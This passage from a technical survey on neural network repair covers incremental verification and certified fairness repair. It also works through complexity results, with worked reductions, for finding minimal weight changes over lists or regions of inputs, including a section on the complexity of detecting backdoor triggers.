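The loop verifies almost the same network in every round, and a standard verifier starts from scratch each time. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that reuses earlier work when only the weights have changed. A verifier's splits form a tree whose leaves are the cases it could settle without further splitting. IVAN starts verifying the changed network from these leaves and splits further only where necessary. It also removes splits that helped little the first time.

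IVAN uses the old tree only to choose where to split and recalculates every bound with the new weights, so the verifier remains complete. In an example with four ReLUs, verifying the changed network from scratch takes nine bound calculations, while reusing the old tree takes five and reusing the pruned tree takes three. In tests, the average speed-up was 3.8 times on ACAS Xu networks and 2.4 times on image classifiers. Ugare and colleagues also prove that the old tree is enough when the weights change by less than a certain amount, which suits a loop that makes small repairs.

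*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses combinations of on and off neurons that the verifier has already ruled out, and reports speed-ups of up to 1.9 times. This works for related queries on the same network, but changing the weights can make a ruled-out combination possible again. The method could still help with the repair step in a binary search for a single-layer repair, because moving to a smaller budget shrinks the constructed network's input region without changing the network itself.

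### Certifying a region without the minimum

PROF, the fairness repair method by Ma and colleagues, certifies whole regions without a loop. It computes a set containing every combination of last-hidden-layer values that the region can produce, then requires the last layer to give the same decision throughout that set. The set usually also includes combinations that the region can't produce, so the guarantee is valid but the repair may be larger than necessary.

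Their small example shows how much bigger. It has inputs x₁ between 0 and 8 and x₂ between −1 and 1, hidden values h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 6x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 6x₂), and the score 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂. The score is 0.2 at ⟨4, 0⟩ but −0.6 at ⟨8, 1⟩, so the decision is inconsistent. Each hidden value can reach 14, but the two never add up to more than 16. A repair that treats them as independent has to prepare for a total of 28. PROF instead uses bounds that are linear in x₁ and x₂, which keep some of the connection between the two values. The smallest L1 change to the last layer depends on which set the repair must cover:

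| Set of hidden values | Largest possible h₁ + h₂ | Smallest L1 change |
|---|---|---|
| independent ranges | 28 | 0.129 |
| PROF's linear bounds | 19.6 | 0.098 |
| the exact set | 16 | 0.075 |

The loop would find the exact minimum of 0.075 after two counterexamples, ⟨8, 1⟩ and ⟨8, −1⟩.

With linear bounds, the lowest score over the set involves products of unknown weights and unknown hidden values. PROF removes these products by using linear programming duality to turn the minimum over hidden values into a maximum over new variables. The weights then appear only in linear conditions, and any allowed values of the new variables give a lower bound on the score.

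Ma and colleagues repaired networks on four data sets, each time for the regions around 100 people. PROF removed all unfair decisions in these regions in every test, taking about 18 seconds on average when one attribute was protected. Average accuracy fell by 2.27 percentage points. PROF succeeded every time partly because of the specification. Setting all the last layer's weights to zero gives everyone the same decision, so PROF's program always has a solution. With other specifications, a set that is too large could leave the program without a solution even though a repair exists.

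PROF therefore gives up the exact minimum so that it can use a single solver call instead of a loop. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) also avoids the loop. It repairs the last layer of a network that serves as a safety certificate for a controller, imposes the certificate's conditions at a finite set of points, and uses a theorem to extend them to the whole state space. *WARP* aims for a minimal change but guarantees the repair only on the listed samples. None of these three methods both guarantees the repair over a whole region and finds an exactly minimal weight change.

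Users can still bound the size of the minimal repair by combining the two approaches, because a halted loop gives a lower bound and a certified repair gives an upper bound. The bounds apply to the same minimum if both approaches start from the same network and can change the same weights. In PROF's example, the loop's first repair has size 0.043 and the certified repair has size 0.098, so the minimum lies between them.

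## How hard optimal repair is for a list of inputs

For a list of inputs, a linear program can find the minimal repair of the last layer, and a verifier can find the minimal repair of one hidden layer, but the tools that change several layers don't guarantee a minimal repair. Complexity theory explains much of this pattern. It classifies yes-or-no questions by how the effort needed to answer them grows with N, the length of the question written out in full. Here the question is whether a repair exists that keeps the weight change within a given limit, and N covers the network, the listed inputs, their conditions and the limit.

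### P, NP and ∃ℝ

The class P contains the questions that some algorithm always answers in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of N. One such question is whether two numbers w₃ and w₄ between −1 and 1 can satisfy w₃ − w₄ ≥ 2. This is the running example's last-layer repair with an L∞ budget of 1. Linear programming algorithms answer questions of this kind in polynomial time, with any number of variables.

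The class NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, can p, q and r each be true or false in such a way that the formula

(p or not q or r) and (not p or not r)

is true? Yes, and "p true, r false" is a certificate. Checking a certificate is quick, but n variables have 2ⁿ combinations, and every known algorithm takes exponential time on some formulas. This problem is called 3-SAT when each bracket, or clause, joins at most three variables or negated variables.

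The class ∃ℝ contains the questions that come down to whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. An example is

x + x = y and x·y = 1.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives 2x² = 1, so x = 1/√2 and y = √2 is a solution. The digits of these numbers never end, so writing them out can't serve as a certificate. A short description such as "1/√2" works here, but nobody knows how to give one for every such system.

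*The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow, 2024) shows that ∃ℝ contains NP by rewriting formulas as conditions on real numbers. The formula above becomes (p = 1 or q = 0 or r = 1) and (p = 0 or r = 0). Every problem in ∃ℝ can be solved with polynomial memory, though perhaps not in polynomial time. Most theorists believe that P, NP and ∃ℝ are all different, but nobody has proved it.

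A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class translates into it in polynomial time. It is complete if it also belongs to the class. For a list of inputs, repair falls into these classes:

| Weights that may change | Weight distance | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| last layer | L1, L2 or L∞ | in P |
| last layer | L0 | NP-complete |
| one hidden layer | L1 or L∞ | NP-complete |
| several layers | L∞ | ∃ℝ-complete |
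| several layers, one input, no shared weights | L∞ | open |
| any layers, weights with a fixed number of digits | any of the four | NP-complete |

### The last layer

Finding a minimal L1 or L∞ repair of the last layer is a linear program, so both problems are in P. Finding a minimal L2 repair is also in P, because minimising a sum of squares under linear constraints is a convex quadratic program, which can be solved in polynomial time.

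These results assume that all the conditions must hold together. A specification that contains "or" can make repairing even the last layer NP-hard, because it can encode a 3-SAT formula. The network has one output whose incoming weights are all 0, and each weight can change by at most 1 (an L∞ budget of 1). Each weight stands for a variable or a negated variable. For each weight, one input activates only the neuron it leaves, with value 1, and the score must be at least 1 or at most −1. The weight must then become 1 (true) or −1 (false). For each variable, an input that activates its neuron and the neuron of its negation must score 0, which makes the two weights opposites. For each clause of three, an input that activates its three neurons must score at least −1. The score is −3 if all three weights are −1 and at least −1 otherwise, so the condition fails only when the whole clause is false.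 A repair therefore exists exactly when the formula can be true.

Under L0 distance, last-layer repair is NP-hard even without any "or" in the requirements. Suppose again that there is one output and that its incoming weights are all 0, but that the score must be at least 1 on every listed input. Each input gives some hidden neurons the value 1 and the rest the value 0. A repair must change at least one weight from an active neuron for each input. Conversely, if a set of weights includes one from an active neuron for each input, raising every weight in the set to 1 is a repair. Minimal repair therefore means finding the smallest group of neurons such that every listed input activates at least one of them. This is the set cover problem, one of the 21 problems on Richard Karp's 1972 list of NP-complete problems. It is closely related to another classical hard problem, finding the solution of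 a linear system with the fewest non-zero entries. Last-layer L0 repair is also in NP, because once a certificate specifies which weights to change, a linear program can find their values.

Minimising L1 distance often gives repairs that change few weights, but not always the fewest. Suppose there are three hidden neurons and three listed inputs, and each input activates a different pair of neurons. Raising any two weights from 0 to 1 is enough to repair the network. But the minimal L1 repair raises all three to 1/2, because this gives an L1 distance of 1.5 instead of 2.

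### One hidden layer

When one hidden layer may change, exchanging the roles of weights and inputs turns the repair into a verification query. Katz and colleagues had argued that such queries belong to NP because an input can serve as the certificate. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, pointed out that this argument doesn't limit how many digits the input might need. They use the activation pattern as the certificate instead. Once the state of every ReLU is known, only linear conditions remain, and linear programming can check in polynomial time whether they have a solution. This also closes the gap in the earlier argument, because a solvable linear program with rational coefficients always has a solution of polynomial length.

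For repair, the certificate gives the value of every binary variable in the mixed-integer program. In the running example, with a safety gap of 0.1 and a budget of 0.73, "first neuron on, second neuron off" is a certificate. If the number of binary variables stays below a fixed limit, a computer can try every combination of their values, so the problem is in P.

The proof that this problem is NP-hard can start from a network that Wurm builds to count the true clauses in a formula. Each variable has an input z, where 1 means true and 0 means false. The network computes two values from it:

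value of the variable = 2·ReLU(z − 1/2) − 2·ReLU(z − 1),
value of its negation = 2·ReLU(1/2 − z) − 2·ReLU(−z).

The first rises from 0 to 1 as z goes from 1/2 to 1, and the second rises from 0 to 1 as z goes from 1/2 down to 0. Each clause adds up the values of its parts and caps the sum at 1, using ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1). The output is the total over all m clauses. Wurm proves three facts about this network:

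- If every input is 0 or 1, the output is the number of true clauses.
- Rounding inputs above 1/2 to 1 and all others to 0 never lowers the output.
- If every input is 1/2, the output is 0.

The second fact means that the output can reach m only if some true-or-false assignment makes every clause true.

The reduction to repair adds a layer in front of the counting network, with one neuron per variable. A new input feeds all of these neurons through weights of 1/2, without biases. The list contains one input, the number 1, for which the output must be at least m. Only the new weights may change, with an L∞ budget of 1/2. Because the input is 1, each weight's value passes unchanged into the counting network as the input for one variable. The original network outputs 0 and breaks the specification. If the formula is satisfiable, changing each weight to 0 or 1 to match a satisfying assignment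 repairs the network within the budget; otherwise, no repair exists. An algorithm for this kind of repair would therefore solve 3-SAT.

For the formula above, m is 2. Raising p's weight to 1 and lowering r's to 0 makes both clauses true, and q's weight can stay at 1/2.

Wurm's second fact covers all real inputs, not only those between 0 and 1. If the formula can't be true, the output stays at or below m − 1 however much the weights change. Deciding whether a hidden layer has any repair, with no limit on its size, is therefore NP-hard too. An algorithm that always found a repair even within a thousand times the minimum size could be used to decide whether a repair exists, so it can't run in polynomial time unless P = NP.

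In this construction, two ReLU layers follow the layer that changes. One is enough to make repair NP-hard, because Sälzer and Lange prove that verification is NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer, and the same constant input turns their verification problem into a repair problem. If no ReLU layer follows the layer that changes, repair for one listed input and two labels is easy, as in the running example.

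### Several layers, and the link to training

When several layers may change, fixing the activation pattern still leaves products of unknown weights, so the NP certificate for one layer doesn't work. The problem is still in ∃ℝ, because it can be written as a polynomial system with one variable for each free weight and one for each neuron's value on each listed input.

Research on training shows that this problem is also hard for ∃ℝ. Exact training is the problem of deciding whether a network of a given architecture can reproduce a list of target outputs. It is the special case of repair in which the original network has every weight set to 0, the repaired network must give the target output on each listed input, and the weight changes can be of any size.

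Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021) prove in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* that exact training is ∃ℝ-complete even for networks with only one hidden layer and three outputs. The result doesn't depend on ReLUs, because the proof uses identity neurons, which output their weighted sum unchanged. The proof starts from systems of equations of the form x + y = z or x·y = 1, which are enough to build any polynomial. For example, 1/x − 1/(x + 1) is the inverse of x² + x, so inverting it and subtracting x gives x².

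The network represents the unknowns as weights. Two data points encode the constraint x·y = 1. In the first, an input of 1 passes through a weight y and then a weight z, and the target is 1, so y·z = 1. In the second, inputs of 1 pass along two paths that contribute x and −z to the output, and the target is 0, so x = z. Together, these equations give x·y = 1.

This proof depends on leaving out carefully chosen connections. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) notes that these networks would be easy to train if they were fully connected, because training identity neurons would reduce to factorising a matrix. It proves that exact training remains ∃ℝ-complete for fully connected networks with two inputs, one hidden layer of ReLUs and two outputs. Different weights can produce the same function in these networks, so the proof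 represents each unknown by the slope of one piece of the function rather than by a weight. The two outputs share the same hidden neurons, so they bend at the same places, and this links their slopes in a way that can encode x·y = 1. The proof also shows that some training problems with whole-number data can be solved exactly only with irrational weights. With only one output, the problem is in NP.

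These hard training problems need long lists. If a fully connected network with one hidden layer has more hidden neurons than there are listed inputs, some choice of weights and biases fits any targets that don't contradict each other. For example, Goldberger and colleagues' digit recogniser has 150 hidden neurons, so it can fit any targets for ten different images. If all its weights and biases may change, it can always be repaired for those images, and the only question is how small the repair can be.

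### Small budgets

Repair starts from a network that is already nearly right, whereas exact training starts from nothing. Wurm proves that a small budget still doesn't make repair easier in the worst case.

Wurm asks whether hardware errors in the stored weights, each within its own limit, can push the output into an unsafe region. If the unsafe region is replaced by the set of outputs that satisfy a specification, this becomes the question of whether a repair exists. Wurm also lets the input vary, but the hardness proof fixes it at 1, so the result applies to repair for one listed input.

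The proof again encodes equations of the forms x + y = z and x·y = 1, this time with every unknown confined to a short interval:

1. For each unknown, a free weight connects the input to a neuron. The input is 1, so the neuron's value equals the weight.
2. For each equation x + y = z, the specification requires the corresponding sum of neuron values.
3. For each equation x·y = 1, a new free weight q appears on two connections. One leads from the input to a new neuron, whose value is q. The other leads from x's neuron to a second new neuron, whose value is q·x. The specification requires q = y and q·x = 1.

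All other weights stay fixed at 1. Suppose the equations are x + x = y and x·y = 1, and the original weights are x = 0.7, y = 1.4 and q = 1.4. Then q = y and x + x = y hold, but q·x is 0.98 instead of 1. The only repair with positive weights is x = 1/√2 and y = q = √2. Its L∞ distance from the original weights is √2 − 1.4, or about 0.0142.

Wurm shows that the problem remains ∃ℝ-complete even if no weight may move by more than 1/Pᶜ, where P is the number of weights and c is any fixed constant. With c = 2 and 1,000 weights, for example, each weight could move by at most one millionth. The limits may differ from weight to weight, but the result also holds for a single L∞ budget if the specification adds linear conditions that keep each unknown within its interval.

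The same construction works with ReLUs because all its values are positive. It works even with identity neurons, so the difficulty comes from multiplying weights, not from switching neurons on and off.

Wurm's proof requires q to appear on two connections. This is possible in convolutional layers, which apply the same weights to every part of an image, but not in ordinary layers. If each weight has only one connection, one listed input can show the product q·x but not q itself. The complexity of that case is open, though for ReLU networks it is at least NP-hard because it includes repair of a single hidden layer.

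A second listed input removes the obstacle. It can set x's neuron to 1, so that the connection that computed q·x now gives q. For the same two equations, take a network with three inputs and two hidden neurons. The first input reaches the first hidden neuron through x, the second input reaches it through a fixed weight of 1, and the third input reaches the second hidden neuron through y. Three outputs give q times the first hidden value, the first hidden value itself, and the second hidden value. Three listed inputs are then enough:

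| Listed input | Outputs | Condition | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨1, 0, 0⟩ | q·x, x, 0 | first output is 1 | q·x = 1 |
| ⟨0, 1, 1⟩ | q, 1, y | first output equals third | q = y |
| ⟨1, 0, 1⟩ | q·x, x, y | third output is twice the second | y = x + x |

Larger systems follow the same pattern, with two listed inputs for each inversion and one for each sum. Therefore, if the other weights stay fixed, repair for a list of inputs is ∃ℝ-complete for ordinary networks too, even with very small budgets.

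All these proofs require some outputs to match exactly. A ReLU network can combine the equations into a single specification h ≤ 0, where the output h is the sum of the absolute errors. But h is never negative, so a repair must still make every error exactly zero. The proofs don't apply if the specification tolerates a small error. Abrahamsen and colleagues likewise leave open whether it is hard to train a network to within a small distance of the optimum.

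### From the worst case to actual repairs

Real computers store weights with a fixed number of digits. For a list of inputs, this puts repair back in NP whichever layers may change, because the new weights are a certificate that a computer can check by measuring their distance from the original and running the network on each input. The problem is still NP-complete, since the 3-SAT construction needs only weights of 0, 1/2 and 1. Fixed precision doesn't make exhaustive search practical, because with 8 bits per weight, even ten free weights have 2⁸⁰ combinations, or about 10²⁴.

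The difference between NP and ∃ℝ matters more for the choice of software. Wurm points out that no mixed-integer linear program of polynomial size can encode the several-layer problem exactly unless NP = ∃ℝ. Highly developed general-purpose solvers exist for NP problems. Bertschinger and colleagues note that there are none for ∃ℝ-complete problems, and that the known exact methods take at least exponential time in the number of variables. Heuristics can still work well. Gradient descent, for example, trains networks with millions of neurons, though generally without guaranteeing an optimal result.

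For a single hidden layer, freeing only a few weights makes exact repair easier. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, study how verification time depends on the number of inputs d. For a network with ℓ layers of at most n neurons, listing all its linear pieces and solving a linear program on each takes about

n^((ℓ−1)·d)

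steps, times a polynomial in N. In the repair query, d is the number of free weights and ℓ counts the layers from the changed one to the output. With r listed inputs, the joined network is r times as wide.

Suppose a repair involves 500 ReLU copies, one for each of 50 neurons on each of ten listed inputs, and each copy switches along a straight line in the plane of two free weights. Five hundred lines cut a plane into at most 125,251 regions, so an exact method has to solve at most that many linear programs, instead of one for each of the 2⁵⁰⁰ on/off patterns. With ten free weights, the limit rises to about 2.5 × 10²⁰.

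This growth is probably unavoidable. Froese and colleagues show that, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, no algorithm can verify every network in time N raised to a power that grows more slowly than d. The hypothesis is that 3-SAT with n variables can't be solved in time 2 raised to a power that grows more slowly than n. Their proof starts from a version of the clique problem in which each point of a graph has one of k colours. The task is to decide whether the graph contains k points of different colours that are all joined to one another.

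Each point in the graph gets a whole number, chosen so that no two pairs of points have numbers with the same sum. The network has k inputs, one per colour. Its output rises by up to 1 for each input that is close to the number of a point of its colour, and by up to 1 for each pair of inputs whose sum is close to that of two joined points. The output reaches its maximum, k + k(k − 1)/2, only if the inputs match k points, one of each colour, that are all joined to each other. As in the 3-SAT construction, a constant input of 1 lets k free weights replace the k inputs, so the same limit applies to repairing one hidden layer.

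Adding random noise to a network's weights probably does not make verification easy in general. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) considers networks whose weights lie between −1 and 1, and changes every weight and bias independently, with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005. It proves that if a sound and complete verifier took polynomial time on average after such noise, whatever the original network, then every problem in NP would have a fast randomised algorithm, which theorists consider about as unlikely as P = NP. Noise might have helped because hard problems might depend on weights that fit together exactly, whereas training leaves weights with irregular values. It does help the simplex method for linear programs, which can take exponential time but takes only polynomial time on average after small random changes to the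 numbers in the problem.

The proof uses formulas with m clauses that either are satisfiable or have at least a tenth of their clauses false under every assignment. Telling these two kinds apart is NP-hard. Soltanalian turns each formula into a network with four ReLUs per clause. The network's highest output is m/3 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 3m/10 otherwise. A threshold halfway between these values is m/60 away from each. The combined effect of the noise also grows in proportion to m, but with probability at least 1 − e^(−m/8) it is too small to change the answer. For the smallest formulas in the proof, which have 64 clauses, this probability is more than 99.96%.

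Soltanalian's networks take inputs between 0 and 1. Free weights that start at 1/2 can replace these inputs, because an L∞ budget of 1/2 lets each weight take any value in that range. Adding this noise to all the fixed weights and biases therefore doesn't make every single-layer repair easy either.

The theorem concerns networks designed to be hard before the noise was added, and Soltanalian says it doesn't predict how long a verifier takes on trained networks. The theorem also doesn't rule out fast algorithms when few neurons are undecided, which is common in repairs with a small budget.

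## How hard optimal repair is for a region of inputs

Even checking a repair over a region of inputs requires a verifier, and searching for one means repeating that check for every candidate. As a result, region repair falls in complexity classes above NP.

### Checking a proposed repair

The class co-NP, the counterpart of NP, contains the questions for which every "no" has a short certificate. One example is whether a logical formula is false for every assignment of true and false to its variables. A single assignment that makes the formula true proves that the answer is no, but nobody knows a short certificate for "yes" that works for all formulas.

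Checking whether a network meets its specification throughout a region is in co-NP, because a single counterexample proves that it does not. Sälzer and Lange proved that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, so the check is co-NP-complete. Repair with a budget of zero is the same problem, since only the original network lies within distance zero. Region repair is therefore co-NP-hard under every weight distance.

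Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* that the check is co-NP-complete even for networks with four neurons per layer and one input between 0 and 1, if the number of layers can grow. They store a whole true-or-false assignment in the base-4 digits of that input, with 1 for true and 3 for false. The check takes polynomial time with one neuron per layer, and its complexity with two or three is an open question.

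### The last layer

Region repair of the last layer is no harder than the check if the weights are continuous, the budget limits the L1 or L∞ distance, and all the conditions must hold together. For each input, the weight changes that work form a convex set, meaning that the average of two of them also works. To repair the whole region, it is enough to repair the corners of the network's linear pieces, and there are finitely many. By Helly's theorem, if finitely many convex sets in p dimensions have no point in common, some p + 1 of them have none. So if p weights may change and no repair fits the budget, there are at most p + 1 inputs that no change within the budget can repair together. Those inputs are a short certificate for "no", which a linear program can check. The problem is therefore in co-NP, and the zero-budget case, which is the check itself, makes it co-NP-complete.

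The same theorem shows that if a repair exists, some list of at most p inputs has a minimal repair of the same size as the minimal repair for the whole region. In the running example, the corner ⟨2.9, 4.1⟩ alone has a minimal repair of the same size as the whole square's. The ellipsoid method, an algorithm for linear programs, can find the minimal repair with polynomially many verifier calls. The counterexample loop chooses its weights differently and has no such guarantee.

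### One choice, then every input

When hidden layers may change, the "yes" cases do not form a convex set, and this argument fails. The natural class is then Σ₂ᴾ, which contains problems of deciding whether there is a choice such that a checkable condition holds for all responses. The choice is still a short certificate for a "yes", but checking it is a co-NP problem. In region repair, the certificate is the set of new weights, and a verifier checks it.

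Σ₂ᴾ belongs to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. NP and co-NP form the first level, and each further level adds one more switch between "there is" and "for all". If two neighbouring levels were equal, all higher levels would equal them too. Most theorists believe this doesn't happen.

The class ∃∀ℝ is the counterpart for real numbers. One such question is whether some w satisfies w·x ≤ 1 for every x between 0 and 2, and w = 1/2 does. Schaefer and Štefankovič (2022), in *Beyond the Existential Theory of the Reals*, show that the class stays the same if the conditions may use only strict inequalities, or if all variables must lie between −1 and 1. Every problem in the class can be solved with polynomial memory. They also recall Eduardo Sontag's theorem that, without multiplication of unknowns, the classes for real numbers are exactly the levels of the polynomial hierarchy, so any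 gap between Σ₂ᴾ and ∃∀ℝ comes entirely from that multiplication.

Wurm states region repair as a yes-or-no question. Given a network, a region A of inputs, a set B of acceptable outputs, a set W of permitted weights and a number k, can changing at most k weights, within W, produce a network that sends every input in A to an output in B? Linear inequalities define both A and B.

The paper gives an upper bound for each of two cases:

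- If the new weights come from a finite grid, the problem is in Σ₂ᴾ. The certificate lists the changed weights and their values, and the rest is ordinary verification.
- If the weights are continuous, the problem is in ∃∀ℝ. The weights are the first block of unknowns, and the inputs and neuron values are the second.

Even when only one layer may change, repair over a region involves products of unknowns, because that layer's weights are multiplied by the values entering it, which vary with the input and are unknowns too.

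Wurm conjectures that region repair is complete for Σ₂ᴾ in the first case and for ∃∀ℝ in the second. Schaefer and colleagues found only a handful of problems known to be complete for higher levels of the real hierarchy, such as ∃∀ℝ.

### Backdoor triggers as a question of logic

The same paper does prove Σ₂ᴾ-completeness for a related problem, detecting a backdoor trigger. A trigger is a set of values for a fixed part of the input, such as a small patch of an image. When that part takes these values, the network gives a chosen label whatever the rest of the input is. The problem is to decide whether a trigger exists with values from a given finite list.

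The proof starts from the known Σ₂ᴾ-complete problem of deciding whether some choice of the variables u makes a formula ψ true for every choice of the variables v. The formula ψ is an OR of terms, each of which is an AND of at most three variables or negated variables.

1. Let φ be the negation of ψ. It is a list of m clauses that must all be true. The question is now whether some choice of u makes it impossible to satisfy φ.
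2. Take the network that counts true clauses, from the hardness proof for lists, with one input per variable. The inputs for u form the patch, where only 0 and 1 are allowed. The inputs for v can take any real values.
3. Use the count as the first label's score and the constant m − 1/2 as the second label's. The second label is the one that the trigger must produce.

If a patch makes φ unsatisfiable, the count is at most m − 1 for every v, including values other than 0 and 1, so the second label always wins. If φ is still satisfiable, some v brings the count to m, and the first label wins there. A trigger therefore exists exactly when the answer to the original question is yes.

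For example, let ψ be "u equals v", with one variable of each kind. No u equals both possible values of v, so the answer is no. The negation has two clauses,

(u or v) and (not u or not v),

and the second score is 1.5. If the patch is 1, v = 0 makes both clauses true and the count is 2. If the patch is 0, v = 1 does the same. So there is no trigger.

### From triggers to repair on a grid

A trigger value is an input, while a repair changes weights. As in the hardness proof for lists, a constant input of 1 lets weights stand in for inputs, which turns the proof into one about repair:

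1. Add an input that the region fixes at 1. For each variable in u, add a neuron that receives this input through its own weight and passes the result to the counting network in place of the patch value.
2. Let each input for v range from 0 to 1. These inputs pass through a ReLU unchanged.
3. Set the new weights to 0 in the original network and let each become 0 or 1. Fix all other weights, and let k be the number of new weights.
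4. Require the count to be at most m − 1/2 throughout the region.

Every setting of the free weights is now a choice of u. If that choice makes φ unsatisfiable, the count never exceeds m − 1 and the specification holds. Otherwise, some v made of zeros and ones in the region gives a count of m, which violates the specification. A repair therefore exists exactly when the answer to the original question is yes, and the construction takes polynomial time.

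Together with the upper bound, this derivation proves that region repair on a grid is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, which settles the first of Wurm's two conjectures. The free weights all lie in one layer and each sits on a single connection, so the problem is hard even when only one hidden layer can change. The limit k allows every free weight to change, so even deciding whether any repair exists is Σ₂ᴾ-hard.

### Weights between 0 and 1

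The derivation fails if the free weights can take values between 0 and 1. In the counting network, an input of 1/2 makes a variable and its negation both count as false. In "u equals v", let w be the weight that stands for u:

| w | Highest count over all v | At most 1.5? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | no |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | yes |
| 0.5 | 1 | yes |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | yes |
| 1 | 2 | no |

Every weight from 0.25 to 0.75 repairs the network, even though the answer to the logical question is no. Wurm describes this as letting a player abstain instead of choosing true or false. Wurm leaves open whether detecting triggers with real values is Σ₂ᴾ-hard.

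For repair, extra output conditions can rule out abstention. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, use a small network to force inputs to be 0 or 1, and the same idea works for weights. Give each free weight w an additional output

t = ReLU(1/2 − ReLU(w − 1/2) − ReLU(1/2 − w)).

For w between 0 and 1, t is the distance from w to the nearer endpoint. Requiring t ≤ 0 therefore restricts w to 0 or 1, so region repair with continuous weights is also Σ₂ᴾ-hard. The same argument applies to finer grids, such as 8-bit weights that include 1/2.

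One output condition is enough if, instead of requiring t ≤ 0, the construction adds 6m·t to the count for each free weight. Moving a weight away from 0 or 1 by t lowers the value of a variable or its negation by at most 2t. The clauses contain at most 3m of these, so the count falls by at most 6m·t, and the added term cancels the gain. In the example, w = 0.5 now gives a highest total of 7 instead of 1. The same addition to the first label's score makes trigger detection with real values Σ₂ᴾ-hard, which answers the question the paper leaves open.

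The second conjecture, ∃∀ℝ-completeness, needs more than this. The free weights above multiply only the constant 1, so the construction contains no products of unknowns. Such products do make the problem ∃ℝ-hard when several layers with shared weights may change, even if the region is a single point. The classes for region repair are then:

| Weights that may change | Allowed values | Complexity |
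|---|---|---|
| none (budget of zero) | original weights only | co-NP-complete |
| last layer, L1 or L∞ budget | continuous | co-NP-complete |
| one hidden layer or more | finite grid | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| one hidden layer | continuous | Σ₂ᴾ-hard, in ∃∀ℝ |
| several layers, with shared weights | continuous | Σ₂ᴾ-hard and ∃ℝ-hard, in ∃∀ℝ |

### Rounding a repair

Wurm argues that rounding a continuous repair to the precision in which the network is stored replaces one problem with another. The table for "u equals v" is an extreme case. Starting from w = 0, the minimal continuous repair is 0.25. If the hardware can store only 0 and 1, rounding returns the original faulty weight, and further searching would not help because neither value is a repair. A grid with steps of 0.25 does contain a repair.

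The continuous problem is still informative about the stored network, because every grid repair is also a continuous repair. The continuous minimum is therefore a lower bound on the grid minimum, and if no continuous repair exists, no repair exists on any grid.

The deployed network also rounds each sum and product, so a proof for exact arithmetic may not cover it. Alsmann and colleagues prove that searching for a counterexample under this rounded arithmetic is still NP-complete when the specification is linear. A repair tool could therefore check the network as it will run without moving to a harder complexity class. Specifications that refer to individual bits can be harder. In fixed-point arithmetic, if the network comes with exact weights and the number of bits is given as part of the problem, the search is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory.

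### How many verifier calls a repair can need

A complete verifier decides co-NP problems. If polynomially many calls to it always sufficed to decide a Σ₂ᴾ-hard problem, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. Wurm draws this conclusion for triggers, and the derivation above extends it to region repair. The conclusion still holds if the verifier returns counterexamples, even if it always returns the worst one, because polynomially many yes-or-no questions are enough to reconstruct such an input.

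On a grid, this means that the number of rounds in the counterexample loop can't stay polynomial for all networks unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, because each round consists of a repair for a list, which is an NP problem, and one verifier call. The loop does always stop, since each counterexample rules out at least the weights just tried and there are finitely many settings. Boetius and colleagues note that the termination proofs for similar loops in program synthesis rely on finite sets of inputs. Here a finite set of weights is enough.

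For the loop itself, a small example proves exponential growth without any such assumption. Take n free weights w₁ to wₙ, each 0 in the original network and allowed to become 1, and feed each from a constant input of 1. The other inputs v₁ to vₙ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to at most n − 1. The network computes

D = |w₁ − v₁| + … + |wₙ − vₙ|,

using two ReLUs for each absolute value, and the specification requires D ≥ 1/2.

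If any weight is 0, the input v = w is in the region and gives D = 0, so the specification fails. If all the weights are 1, D is at least 1. The only repair therefore changes every weight. A counterexample to one setting of the weights is less than 1/2 away from that setting. Every other setting is at least 1 away from the first, so it is more than 1/2 away from the counterexample and meets the specification there. Whichever counterexample the verifier chooses, it rules out exactly one setting.

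Under L0, L1 or L2 distance, the loop tries the closest settings first and reaches the right one last, after 2ⁿ − 1 counterexamples, or 1,048,575 with 20 free weights. Trying all ones first would repair this network immediately. But any proof that the repair is minimal needs all 2ⁿ − 1 inputs if it uses only a list of inputs, whereas p inputs are enough for p continuous weights in the last layer.

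A related problem becomes easier when a short list of test inputs can replace the whole region. *The Complexity of ReLU Network Synthesis from a Parameter Multiset* (Myrisiotis, 2026) studies whether one can build a ReLU network that meets a given target from a fixed stock of numbers, using each at most once as a weight or bias. Matching two labelled examples is NP-complete. Matching a given logic circuit on every input of zeros and ones is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, even with only four neurons. Matching a given ReLU network on all real inputs is easier for any fixed number of neurons, because a polynomial-size set of test inputs can tell apart any two candidates that compute different functions. Two NP questions are then enough, because a match exists exactly when some candidate agrees with the target on all the test inputs and no such candidate differs from it elsewhere.

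## Why the smallest weight change may not be the smallest change in behaviour

Users want minimal repairs because they expect a small weight change to preserve the network's other outputs. Majd and colleagues object that staying close to the original weights doesn't guarantee this. A network with two hidden neurons shows why.

### Two ways to raise one output

The network takes a single number x between 0 and 10. Its first hidden neuron has an incoming weight of 0 and a bias of 10, so its value is always 10. The second has an incoming weight of 1 and a bias of −9, so its value is ReLU(x − 9), which stays at 0 up to x = 9 and then climbs to 1. Both outgoing weights are 1, and the output is

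10 + ReLU(x − 9).

Suppose the output at x = 10 must rise from 11 to 12, and only the two outgoing weights may change. The hidden values at x = 10 are 10 and 1, so raising the first weight by 0.1 or the second by 1 would be enough. The minimal L1 repair is therefore to raise the first weight by 0.1.

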